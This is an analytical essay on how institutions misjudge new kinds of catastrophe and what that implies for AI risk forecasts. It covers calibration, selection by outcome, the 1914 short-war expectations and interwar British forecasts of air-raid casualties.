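# Why institutions underestimate unprecedented catastrophes and what that means for AI risk forecasts

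## What it means to underestimate a catastrophe that has never happened

An unprecedented catastrophe is a large disaster whose kind or scale is new to the institution judging it. The First World War was one for the general staffs that had planned for it, and a nuclear exchange would be one for any government today. Armies, ministries and intelligence services still have to estimate such dangers in advance, because budgets, stockpiles and war plans depend on the estimates. Historians and writers on risk have collected many cases in which the estimates were too low. Some authors argue that if institutions underestimated earlier dangers that were new to them, they are probably underestimating the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) too.

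Institutions have also overestimated threats. In 2002 US intelligence agencies assessed that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but US forces found no evidence of them after the invasion. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists this among strategic surprises, along with the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The analysts had reasoned partly from Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons, so experience helped push their estimate too high. It is an open question whether institutions usually underestimate threats, and the answer depends on what counts as an underestimate.

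### Four ways to misjudge a disaster

An institution can misjudge whether a disaster will happen, how severe it will be, how long it will last, and what kind of harm it will do. It can make one of these errors without making the others. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb eventually, but the first test, in August 1949, came years earlier than estimated. In the Schlieffen Plan, Germany rightly anticipated a war with France but assumed that France would fall in six weeks (Marshall, 2011, *The Joker Is Wild*). Builders judged asbestos as a building material, but it also caused cancer.

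In *Grand Strategy*, the official history, Gibbs found that Britain's plans in the 1930s forecast the first months of the Second World War in north-western Europe fairly accurately, but bore no relation to Germany's conquest of Western Europe or Japan's advance across South-East Asia. A critic who writes that Britain "underestimated the war" could therefore mean several things, some of them false.

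The British government now scores likelihood and impact separately in its National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that could strike the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural hazard over five years, and of a malicious act over two. They score impact from 1 to 5 according to the worst consequences across seven dimensions, which range from human welfare to international order. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen gets a likelihood of 5–25% and the top score for impact. In the 2026 edition, officials raised the impact score for a failure of the water supply to the maximum because new analysis, rather than experience of such a failure, pointed to much larger effects on essential services than they had anticipated.

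### Forecasts, planning assumptions and public statements

Of forecasts, planning assumptions and public statements, only forecasts directly record what someone believes will happen. Planners treat an assumption as true so that they can get on with the plan, and officials may choose a public statement to calm people or to defend a budget. Yet critics often quote assumptions and statements as if they were forecasts.

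Britain's Ten Year Rule was a planning assumption that has also been described as resting on a forecast. In August 1919 the government told the armed services to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. *A Ten-Year Rule for Defense Planning* (2001), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes the rule as "premised on the expectation" of a decade without major conflict. In February 1924 the Prime Minister gave Parliament a narrower account, describing an assumption for building up the budget estimates, with provision for expanding trained units in an emergency (Hansard, 1924). Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, had opposed the rule from the start because nobody could call war impossible for the next ten years. David Lloyd George, who led the government in 1919, told the Commons that August, alluding to the Duke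 of Wellington, that there was not likely to be great eagerness for war in that generation. He was defending a reduction in armaments, so the remark is weak evidence of what the Cabinet privately expected.

Scored as a forecast, the original rule was correct, since Britain fought no great war between August 1919 and August 1929. It became wrong because the Cabinet moved the ten years forward. In 1928, at Winston Churchill's urging, the Cabinet made the assumption renew automatically until someone countermanded it. From early September 1929 until the Cabinet abandoned the rule in March 1932, every new ten-year period extended into the Second World War.

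Planners still bear some responsibility for their assumptions. The US military doctrine that Marshall discusses defines an assumption as something planners suppose to be true "in the absence of facts", and it directs subordinate commanders to treat their superiors' assumptions as true until they have proof to the contrary. An assumption can therefore become a belief as it passes down the hierarchy. A later wording of the doctrine, quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, also requires an assumption to be logical and realistic. If planners kept an assumption for years and prepared nothing in case it failed, that is some evidence of what they believed, though weaker than a stated probability.

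Worst-case scenarios describe how bad an event could plausibly be, and a reader who mistook one for a forecast would think the government was exaggerating. The British pandemic scenario has half the population falling ill, but the Cabinet Office states that its scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) reported that the 2009 swine flu was milder than the worst case in the plans, but this did not show that officials had overestimated swine flu. However, planners set aside highly unlikely variations before choosing the worst plausible version of an event, so they may well exclude a catastrophe without precedent.

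### Bias, overconfidence and calibration

Suppose two ministries each judge twenty possible events. Ministry A gives ten of them a 90% chance and the other ten a 10% chance. Seven of the "90%" events happen, and so do three of the "10%" events. Ministry B gives all twenty a 60% chance, and sixteen happen.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and both ministries are badly calibrated. Ministry A is overconfident because its probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than the results justify. But it has no directional bias, or tendency to err repeatedly on the same side, since its probabilities implied ten events in total and ten occurred. Ministry B's probabilities implied twelve events and sixteen occurred, so it erred low. It was not overconfident, because the results would have justified a probability closer to 100%.

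The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score means greater accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.250. Ministry A also scores 0.250, so its confident forecasts were no more accurate than that. Ministry B's probabilities were too low, but it scores 0.200 and was therefore more accurate than Ministry A.

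Proving that officials are overconfident therefore does not prove that they underestimate disasters. The judgments that matter most are also hard to check this way. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), which found heavy overconfidence in surveys of nearly 2,000 national security officials, gives the example of a general who sees a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses it. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky. Telling which requires a large set of such judgments, but in national security the important events are rare, officials seldom state probabilities, and governments often keep the weightiest judgments secret. For an unprecedented catastrophe, there is usually only one such judgment or none. If an agency gave a disaster a 5% chance and it happened, the agency would look foolish, but the outcome alone would not show that 5% was wrong.

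### Three proposed causes

Inexperience is a lack of first-hand feedback on the kind of event in question. If it is distorting an institution's estimates, they should improve once the institution has lived through such an event, and institutions with recent experience should do better than others that had the same information. One reason to expect inexperience to lower estimates is the "Lucretius problem", which *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes as the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones, so that people prepare for no flood larger than the largest on record. The paper argues that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from AI is that analysts cannot list the possible catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities, and that the Lucretius problem makes this obstacle worse. But people can also imagine something they have never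 seen as worse than it is, and the paper's method is meant to temper overreaction as well as complacency. Inexperience alone is therefore a reason to expect large errors, but not specifically underestimates.

Doctrine is an organisation's settled teaching about how to do its task, and it determines what the organisation measures and plans for. If an estimate leaves out what falls outside the organisation's job, even though somebody in the organisation or elsewhere already had the missing knowledge, that suggests doctrine caused the gap. If nobody had the knowledge, the cause was ignorance rather than doctrine.

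Incentives are the rewards and penalties for giving one forecast rather than another. Their influence shows when officials' private estimates differ from their official ones, or when estimates change with the rewards while the evidence stays the same. Incentives can push a forecast up or down, depending on who gains. An air force that wants more bombers has reason to exaggerate a threat, while a finance ministry that wants savings has reason to play it down.

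Other explanations compete with these three, and a case that one of them explains better should not count as evidence for the argument. Langan Riekhof and Lin put deception by an adversary first, as when Russia presented its build-up before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as training exercises. They also point to leaders absorbed in current events, and to the legal and cultural barriers that kept American agencies from sharing information in time before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

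### The argument about AI

Much AI forecasting concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Papers define the term differently. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats world economic growth of at least 15% in a year as probably necessary for transformative AI, though perhaps not sufficient. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, presents forecasts for five scenarios and deliberately draws no conclusion about economic impact. Transformative AI need not be a catastrophe under any of these definitions, so a forecast of when it will arrive is not an estimate of harm.

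The argument from past failures to AI can be set out in five steps:

1. Institutions have misjudged past disasters that were new to them.
2. Their errors ran mostly low.
3. Inexperience, doctrine and incentives explain those errors.
4. The same causes are present where people and institutions judge AI.
5. Therefore, present forecasts of AI risk are probably too low.

Few people would dispute step 1, since almost everyone misjudges new things. The argument depends mostly on step 2. Step 3 requires an explanation of why the errors were underestimates as well as why they were large. Step 4 holds only if the same causes bias AI forecasts in the same direction, which is not obvious, because an AI company may gain from playing down its product's danger or from advertising its power. The conclusion also assumes, though the list omits this, that forecasters have not already corrected for the problem.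 A forecaster who raised an estimate after reading about 1914 should not raise it again for the same reason.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a shorter version of the argument. It claims that researchers have underestimated the pace of AI progress for over a decade, and that governments and companies relying on such forecasts prepare too late. That evidence concerns what AI systems can do, and a forecaster who underestimates next year's test scores might still correctly estimate, or even overestimate, the chance of a disaster.

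### Why famous failures are a poor sample

Choosing cases because a disaster happened makes low estimates look like mistakes, however good the forecasters were. If an agency correctly gives each of ten unrelated dangers a 5% chance, the chance that at least one will strike is about 40%. If one does, investigators will find the 5% estimate in the files and historians will write about the agency's complacency, but nobody will write about the other nine estimates.

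Hindsight makes the collection look worse still. In psychological experiments, people who knew how an episode had ended overestimated how much they would have known otherwise, and how much other people had known at the time. Once people know the outcome, they notice the facts that point to it and forget the rest. A warning that was surrounded by contradictory reports then seems like the only sensible reading of them.

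Warnings that came to nothing leave far less evidence. Hansen and Tickner observe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a well-known collection on health and environmental hazards, are "false negatives", in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The agency acknowledged that its first volume, published in 2001, lacked false alarms. Finding them is harder than it sounds. An earlier review of alleged regulatory false alarms, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), found enough cases wrongly labelled as false alarms to need a classification of them. Successful precautions add to the confusion, because a danger that people averted in time can later look as if it never existed.

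Selection by outcome also affects the literature on AI. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, pairs thirteen ways in which such a system could go wrong with historical cases where a similar pattern did serious harm. These cases are good evidence that a type of failure can occur, but the essay's method leaves out cases where the pattern appeared and did no harm, so readers can't tell from it how often that happened.

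The remedy is to choose the cases before looking at how they ended. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* recommends that forecasters start with a reference class, the set of past events they treat as comparable to the new one, and count cases instead of reasoning from a vivid story. Forecasters can be judged the same way. The British register of 2026 contains 95 risks and scenarios, and in 2031 anyone will be able to check how many of its five-year estimates came true. For unprecedented catastrophes, the reference class is small by definition, and somebody has to decide which past events are similar enough to include.

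## Europe in 1914: what general staffs expected and what they got

The First World War is a standard example of a failed forecast. Writers choose it because it ended badly, so it can't show how often general staffs misjudge wars. But European officers and ministers left a large record of what they expected, which historians have used to work out what kind of mistake they made. The usual view by the 1980s was that Europe's leaders had expected a short war, but more recent work finds that many senior planners feared a long one and took the risk.

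### The plans and the outcome

In August 1914 all the continental great powers attacked. Every one of these offensives had failed by mid-September, as the historian Stig Förster recounts in *Dreams and Nightmares* (1999). The four years of fighting that followed harmed France and Britain almost as badly as they harmed the losers.

Germany had the most exact timetable. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of its General Staff, set out the plan in a December 1905 memorandum, described in Oliver Stein's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (1914-1918-Online, 2021). German armies would march through Belgium and the Netherlands, go round the French frontier fortresses and annihilate the French army south-west of Paris about forty days after mobilisation. They would then turn east against Russia. Schlieffen never worked out the eastern half, and he wrote when defeat by Japan and a revolution had left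 Russia very weak. From about 1910 German intelligence could see that Russia was learning to mobilise faster, which undermined one of the plan's basic assumptions.

Germany began to mobilise on 2 August 1914 and signed the armistice on 11 November 1918, 1,562 days later. The war in the west lasted about 39 times as long as Schlieffen had allowed for beating France. According to *Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen 2025), some Russian and French planners also expected a short war, thinking it would end within four months if Britain joined in and cut Germany off from overseas trade. Britain fought for 51 months, nearly thirteen times as long. Lord Kitchener, who became Britain's war minister in August 1914, correctly predicted that the war would last at least three years.

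Kitchener's figure was a forecast, but Schlieffen's forty days was a timetable for one campaign. It set out what had to happen for Germany to win, which was not necessarily what he or his successors expected.

### The short-war illusion and the cult of the offensive

Lancelot Farrar, a historian of Germany, popularised the phrase "short-war illusion" in the 1970s. He argued, in part, that military and foreign-policy assumptions explained the outbreak of the war better than public opinion or domestic politics did.

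*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) extended the argument from Germany to Europe. Repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win, and win quickly. The German Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spoke of a "brief storm". Émile Driant, a member of the French parliament, said in 1912 that the first great battle would decide the whole war. The British general R.C.B. Haking wrote that the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens".

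Ferdinand Foch, a French general who later commanded the Allied armies, argued that better firearms were bound to help the attacker, and he gave a calculation to prove it. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man fires ten times a minute, the attackers' surplus grows to 10,000.

Foch's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a man running across a field and a man lying in a trench are equally easy to hit. A realistic correction for this reverses his result. If the trench makes a defender only a tenth as likely to be hit, the attackers' 2,000 bullets are equivalent to 200, against 1,000 from the defenders. At ten shots a minute, the figures become 2,000 and 10,000, so faster firing increases the defenders' advantage from 800 to 8,000.

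Other officers admitted that defenders had the advantage in a firefight but still favoured attack. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi held that defence was the stronger form of fighting, but that attack was far superior in the conduct of a war as a whole. British and French officers argued that attacking raised the troops' morale, and that troops with high enough morale could overcome the defenders' firepower.

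Van Evera argues that these beliefs helped cause the war as well as increasing its casualties. If attackers have the advantage, even a small lead in mobilising can win much territory. Each government then has a reason to mobilise first and hide its plans, and one that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight soon.

Snyder argued in *The Ideology of the Offensive* that biases in the way military organisations think led planners in France, Germany and Russia to offensive strategies, even when the country's aim was self-defence. The title of one of the book's chapters on Germany, "The 'Necessary' Is Possible", sums up how a planner can come to believe in the only plan that would work.

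The traditional account is still in use. CSBA's *The Most Terrifying Lesson of World War I* (2014), a commentary from an American defence think tank, argued that leaders in 1914 had the wrong kind of experience. Prussia had beaten France quickly in 1870, and European armies had since spent much of their time overwhelming poorly equipped opponents in the colonies. The commentary warned that American planners were making the same mistake after easy victories over weaker armies. Expectations of a short war returned in 2022 and 2026.

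Much of Van Evera's evidence, however, consists of speeches, training regulations and books written to persuade. An officer who tells recruits that attack always succeeds may be trying to make them brave. Officers could also believe in attacking without expecting a short war. Foch himself wrote that Napoleon had opened an age of national wars, which would absorb all of a nation's resources.

Joseph Joffre, the French commander, is a similar case. He did not expect one battle to settle the war, although he declared in 1912 that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". The historians whose work Morgan-Owen reviews find that his attacks in August 1914 had the limited purpose of holding German troops in the west while Russia attacked in the east, and in time persuading Germany's leaders to negotiate.

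### What planners thought about a long war

Schlieffen was convinced that Germany could defeat France within weeks. His successor from 1906, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, doubted it and eventually became convinced that the war would be long, but he kept developing Schlieffen's plan. Two leading German military theorists, Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume, also expected a long war.

The Prussian War Ministry expected a short war. Its officials reasoned that modern economies were so sensitive to disruption that whichever side lost the early battles would give up. The ministry, rather than the General Staff, controlled the army's equipment, and according to 1914-1918-Online, it blocked Moltke's attempts to build up long-term stocks. Within months of the outbreak of war, all the main armies were short of shells.

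The strongest evidence about Moltke's beliefs is a change he made to Schlieffen's plan. Schlieffen had meant to send part of the army through the Netherlands. Moltke decided not to invade the country, so that a blockaded Germany could go on importing supplies through a neutral neighbor, which he called its "wind pipe". The narrower route through Belgium meant that the army had to seize the fortress of Liège at the very start of the war, which left less time for diplomacy. A general sure of victory in six weeks would not have needed the supply route. The decision is better evidence than a pessimistic remark would be, because Moltke accepted a riskier attack to keep that route open.

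The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) argues that Germany planned for a short war because it was not rich enough to win a long one, especially if Britain joined France and Russia. It also could not copy Frederick the Great, who in the eighteenth century had avoided battle and worn his enemies down, because that strategy had prolonged his wars and exhausted Prussia's economy. German planners chose a quick offensive because it was the only kind of war they thought they could win.

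The revised account has a difficulty that the historian Allan Mitchell raised about an early version. Reviewing *Lange und kurze Wege in den Ersten Weltkrieg*, Mitchell (1998) noted that Förster had not satisfactorily explained why Moltke kept the plan if he thought it would probably fail, or why he kept urging Germany to strike first. Förster had said that a firm judgment needed more research.

The General Staff may have favoured war in 1914 partly because it expected Germany's chances to get worse. Its officers calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be so strong that Germany would have hardly any prospect of victory. They also considered war inevitable, and in December 1912 Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better". To illustrate with invented numbers, if he gave the plan a 30% chance of success in 1914 and a 10% chance in 1917, and war was certain to come, fighting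 at once was the better bet even though he expected to lose. On this reading, his most damaging mistake was to treat the war as inevitable, because a 30% chance of winning is a poor reason to start a war that might otherwise never happen.

British leaders had less reason to fear a long war, and they prepared for one almost as soon as the fighting began. The Cabinet's decisions suggest that ministers took Kitchener's forecast of a three-year war seriously, although the historian Bernadotte Schmitt wrote in 1958 that people did not take it very seriously. Ministers agreed, with little argument, to raise a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915. On 15 August Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, proposed new destroyers and submarines, none of which would enter service before the middle of 1915. The government also insured merchant shipping against war risks,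 bought up sugar and requisitioned millions of tons of commercial shipping.

Even the saying that the war would be "over by Christmas" is weaker evidence than it looks that people expected a short war. Morgan-Owen traces it to the pressure on British men to join the army, when people used it to criticize those who had not yet enlisted. Other people hoped for a short war as a way of coping.

Most of this British evidence dates from after the declaration of war, so it doesn't prove that ministers expected a long war when they were deciding whether to fight. There is some earlier evidence. Before 1914 the General Staff was trying to speed up the arrival of troops from India and the Dominions, and it knew they would still take months.

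Morgan-Owen concludes that it is now hard to believe there was a consensus among military or political leaders on any side that the war would be short. That seems right, but many individuals did expect a short war, including officials in the Prussian War Ministry who had the power to act on that belief. Even people who knew that a war could last for years did not necessarily foresee what those years would be like, and senior officers went on misunderstanding the war long after it had started.

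### What observers saw in Manchuria

European armies had a recent war to learn from. In 1904 and 1905 Russia and Japan fought in Manchuria with machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and modern artillery. At Port Arthur, a fortified Russian naval base, the Japanese made four frontal offensives. None completely broke the defences, according to an article by the Austrian army, the Bundesheer, though the fourth took high ground that made it possible to destroy the Russian fleet.

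The British armed forces tried harder to learn from the Russo-Japanese War than from any previous foreign campaign, as Philip Towle shows in his half of *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War* (Lone and Towle, 1998). They sent some very senior officers to observe it and produced three official histories. Several observers, on both sides of the front, reported that infantry now had to spread out to survive. The British had already adopted looser formations during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, when South African farmers with modern rifles held up their army.

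After the Russo-Japanese War, conservative officers in Britain preferred to credit Japan's victory to the courage of its soldiers and to its wide movements round the Russian flanks. Their view gradually prevailed, and British tactics became more conservative as the war receded. Cavalry had achieved little in Manchuria, but most military observers blamed this on the poor quality of the Russian and Japanese horsemen or on unsuitable ground. Sir Montagu Gerard, who led the British observers on the Russian side, saw more clearly than many colleagues how warfare was changing, and he wrote some of the best reports. He died during the campaign, and the army never printed his reports.

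Selective reading sometimes led to the right answer. Captain Pakenham, who watched the naval war from the Japanese fleet, reported that battles would take place at very long range and that each gun crew should aim for itself. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, accepted the point about range but rejected the one about aiming, and the First World War proved him right on both. Fisher's existing ideas were better than the cavalry officers', but he had used them to judge the reports in much the same way.

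British gunners also had a clear warning from Manchuria, where artillery had fired with devastating effect from behind cover at targets the crews could not see. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, which draws on a 2006 chapter by the historian and retired general Jonathan Bailey, younger British officers tried to have the army adopt this method, called indirect fire, but their seniors overruled them. One of the opponents was Colonel John Headlam. On 26 August 1914, by then a brigadier general, he placed his guns in the open at Le Cateau in northern France, between 50 and 200 metres from the infantry's front line. When two battery commanders moved their guns to cover, Headlam ordered them back. The British lost the battle after eight hours of bombardment. Having seen the results himself, Headlam helped to modernise the army's methods in 1915, but he later wrote in the artillery's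 official history for the period that indirect fire had been impractical before 1914.

Other armies drew mixed conclusions. The Germans greatly expanded their field army's heavy artillery because they had seen how strong modern defences were. They also thought Japan's victory confirmed that attack worked, despite Japan's huge losses. A French study concluded that even troops willing to sacrifice any number of lives could hardly break through a well-armed and fortified front, but the French army still believed in attack.

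The generals of 1914 knew about the machine gun. Every great power had sent observers to the war in Manchuria, and staff officers studied their reports in detail. HistoryNet calls it "laughable" to suppose that the generals had failed to note the war's lessons. But the war could be read as evidence for or against attacking, since the Japanese had suffered terribly and had also won. Bailey argues that their attacks succeeded only where Russian morale collapsed. An officer who wanted to believe in the offensive could conclude that good troops could cause such a collapse whenever they attacked.

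### Ivan Bloch's forecast

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who claimed no military authority, spent eight years studying future war and published the results in six volumes in the late 1890s. His reasoning began with the rifle. A soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and with smokeless powder, smoke no longer gave away his position. Older bullets rose high and came down at a single distance, but the new ones flew almost flat and could hit anyone along their path.

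Bloch cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 out of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards, and he inferred that everyone would dig in. *The Great War* (2016), from the German Historical Institute London, summarises his argument that defenders in deep trenches behind barbed wire, with machine guns and rapid-fire cannon, would always have the advantage. Commanders would attack in the old way at first and suffer appalling losses. After that, neither side could win a decisive battle, and hunger, bankruptcy and social collapse would determine the outcome.

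Bloch correctly predicted the trenches, the early slaughter, the long deadlock and the importance of economic strength, but he wrongly expected one or two massacres to stop generals from attacking. British and French commanders kept looking for a breakthrough until 1917, and Germany staked its remaining hopes on great offensives in the spring of 1918. Bloch also expected "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations". Four empires did fall, but Britain and France kept their political systems through more than four years of war. He underestimated how much strain a society could bear, as British officials later did when they forecast the effects of air raids.

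Bloch's best-known error was to maintain that a war between the great powers had become impossible, because any government that tried it would be committing suicide. He judged the severity of the disaster far better than most people, but took that severity as a reason it would not happen. This argument works only if governments share the forecast and always have an option that looks safer to them.

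Bloch's success is easy to overrate. Europeans before 1914 could read forecasts of every kind, including so many stories about foreign invasions that P.G. Wodehouse wrote a parody in which nine armies land in England at once. Historians remember Bloch's forecast because events bore it out, and a reader in 1899 could not have known which one to trust. But Bloch gave measurements and a chain of reasoning that officers could compare with the Boer War and then with the war in Manchuria. By his own account, a council of experts told the Russian emperor that every staff officer ought to have the book, and they disagreed with him mainly about the usefulness of the bayonet.

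### Mistaken belief or accepted risk

Inexperience explains less of the misjudgment in 1914 than one might expect. Bloch had never commanded troops, yet he foresaw the deadlock better than most generals. Russia had fought in Manchuria and still went on the attack. The Ottoman Empire, Italy, Bulgaria and Romania had all fought wars shortly before 1914, yet they entered this one after its destructiveness had become plain. Experience had some effect on tactics, since the British army loosened its formations after the Boer War, but it drifted back as memories faded. The military historian Sir Michael Howard, whom the Modern War Institute quotes, blamed the worst losses on inefficiency, inexperience and the difficulty of combining fire with movement on such a scale, rather than on faulty doctrine. If he is right, inexperience hurt the way armies fought more than it hurt their forecasts.

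The evidence is stronger for doctrine as a cause of the tactical mistakes. The British army had good reports on dispersed infantry and indirect fire, so ignorance can't explain the mistakes. Senior officers set the reports aside because the reports conflicted with settled ideas about how to fight.

Doctrine explains Germany's decision to gamble on a short war much less well. Part of the problem was that the General Staff planned operations, the War Ministry controlled supplies and the navy made its own plans. Only the emperor had the authority to coordinate them, and he lacked the ability. As a result, Germany planned the first campaign almost day by day but did very little planning for the war as a whole.

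Incentives also played a part. Förster argues that German military leaders were willing to risk war partly to preserve "their elevated position in German society", which rested on their claim to be able to deliver victories. Admitting that it could not win would have undermined the General Staff's own importance. The historian Holger Herwig reached a similar conclusion and wrote of a "much darker side" to the decision for war. Leaders in Austria-Hungary and Russia took the risk for a different reason, fearing that inaction would make them look weak. Such pressures can lead people to act against their own estimates without changing them.

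Military expectations in 1914 were therefore only partly wrong. Many officers were wrong about how infantry could cross ground under fire from modern weapons, and the Prussian War Ministry was wrong about how soon a losing country would give up. But Moltke expected a long war and still helped to start it, so a more accurate forecast of its length would have told him little new. His case suggests that institutions may knowingly risk a disaster when they believe waiting would be worse, and it is poor evidence that they underestimate disasters.

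## British forecasts of air-raid deaths, 1922 to 1941: a new danger overestimated

After the First World War, British officials came to expect the next war to open with a massive air attack on London, a "knock-out blow" meant to end the war within weeks. Nobody had experienced such an attack, and officials greatly overestimated how many people it would kill. Their forecast is unusually easy to check because it was numerical and the government later counted the bombs, the dead and the damaged houses.

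### Fifty casualties per ton

*The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), traces the forecast to the First World War. Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties (people killed or injured), or sixteen per ton. For London, which was more crowded, the Air Staff, the planners of the Royal Air Force (RAF), calculated 121 casualties per ton for two daytime raids in 1917–18 and 52 for sixteen night raids. In 1924 they rounded the night figure and assumed that each ton dropped on a crowded city would cause fifty casualties, a third of them fatal.

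They also had to estimate the weight of bombs an enemy would drop. The worst German raid had dropped three tons on London. In 1922 Arthur Balfour, then presiding over the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main defence planning body, wrote that a continental enemy could drop 75 tons a day on the city indefinitely. The table gives the later estimates, with the 1924 multiplier applied to all of them.

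| Year of estimate | Tons of bombs a day | Casualties a day at fifty per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 | 3,750 |
| 1924 | 100, then 75, then 50 | 5,000, then 3,750, then 2,500 |
| 1934 | 150 | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 | 32,200 |
| 1939 | 700 | 35,000 |

The jump in 1937 came from a new estimate of German strength. The Air Staff expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to carry 2,250 tons a day. They subtracted a third for bombers that would attack France, and more for British defences, bad weather and breakdowns, which left 644 tons. They added that the Germans loved the "Kolossal" and might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first twenty-four hours, although this was far more than they had calculated the entire force could carry in a day.

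Dropping 700 tons of bombs a day for sixty days, at fifty casualties per ton, would cause 2.1 million casualties, including 700,000 deaths. The official figure was a little lower. In 1937, to estimate the cost of compensating victims, the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed 600,000 killed and 1.2 million injured in sixty days, as Titmuss reports in *The Expected Consequences*. At fifty casualties per ton, those 1.8 million casualties imply 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 a day, close to the Air Staff's estimate of 644 that year.

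Other departments planned on the same basis. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office envisaged mass graves and burning bodies in lime, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 local authorities received a million burial forms.

The multiplier was too unreliable to support these forecasts. The Air Staff had divided 1,088 casualties by an estimated 21 tons of bombs, but the official history of the air war put the weight at about 24.5 tons, which lowers the ratio to about 45 casualties per ton. The casualties also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt or killed in a rush for a shelter. Also excluding them lowers the ratio to 38. Over 40% of the casualties came from two raids. A fixed ratio also makes no sense for a long attack on one city,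 because fewer people would be left there to hit each day.

By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of fifty had come from, but they kept multiplying by it. The Ministry of Health had no standing to dispute the Air Staff's estimates and could only work out what those estimates meant for hospitals and mortuaries.

New evidence from the Spanish Civil War made the forecast less accurate. In March 1938, raids on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties with 42 tons of bombs, and the Home Office adopted a new multiplier of 72 casualties per ton. Around the middle of 1939, it received figures covering almost the whole war in Barcelona, where 730 tons of bombs had caused 17.2 casualties per ton. British cities suffered almost the same rate a year later. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the officials concerned saw these later figures,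 or what they made of them.

### What the bombs did

German bombers did not attack London in force until September 1940, and the heavy raids on British cities known as the Blitz lasted until May 1941. According to Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress*, enemy attack killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000. These 295,000 casualties in more than five years were about a sixth of the number the Committee had assumed for sixty days. Airminded's *The expected holocaust*, a historian's comparison of the forecast with Home Office records, finds that the predicted attack was about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz.

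The multiplier used to forecast casualties per ton of bombs was about three times too high. A ton of high explosive dropped at night on a large British city killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, a total of between fifteen and twenty casualties.

The tonnage forecasts were wrong mainly about how fast the bombs would fall. The Air Ministry had warned that nearly 10,000 tons might fall on London in the first fortnight, but German aircraft dropped less than that on London during the entire war. The total weight forecast was not too high. The Committee's sixty-day attack amounted to 36,000 tons, and Titmuss's appendix, *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, puts the weight that fell on the country at about 35,000 tons in 1940 alone and 71,000 tons for the war, including flying bombs and rockets.

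Over the whole war, Britain received twice the forecast weight of bombs but suffered a sixth of the forecast casualties. The average was just over four casualties per ton, a twelfth of what officials had assumed. Their multiplier was about three times too high even for the crowded districts to which it applied, and the remaining factor of four arose because so many bombs fell elsewhere. Even within London, in early 1941, the rate ranged from 2.9 casualties per ton in the most thinly populated areas to about twenty in the densest.

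These tonnages are uncertain. German claims for seven heavy raids were 2.7 times as high as the British estimates. If the German claims were right, each ton harmed even fewer people, and the multiplier was too high by an even larger margin.

### Houses and nerves

Although officials overestimated deaths, they underestimated the damage each ton of bombs would do to houses. A government committee expected bombs to destroy at least 500,000 houses in the first year of a major war and substantially damage another one to two million. Only about 222,000 had been destroyed by the end of the war, but Titmuss concludes that the total damage was greater than expected for the weight of bombs dropped. In the built-up parts of London and other large cities, one ton destroyed ten houses, made 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged another 80, a total of 115. Even if the committee had assumed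 only 36,000 tons of bombs, its forecast would work out at between 42 and 69 houses per ton.

For every civilian killed, bombs drove 35 people from their homes. About 2.25 million people became homeless between the start of the raids and June 1941. The scale surprised the authorities, who had prepared to deal with the dead but had given much less thought to survivors who needed a bed, a meal and somewhere to go the next day.

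In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood forecast what 500 bombers would do to a typical English town, and they happened to choose Coventry. That November Germany bombed Coventry with 330 bombers, which dropped half the number of bombs that the forecast assumed. An official publication later said that the results had exactly confirmed the forecast of damage and casualties. If the damage did match, Bernal and Garwood had underestimated what each bomb would do. Their forecast also did not mention homelessness.

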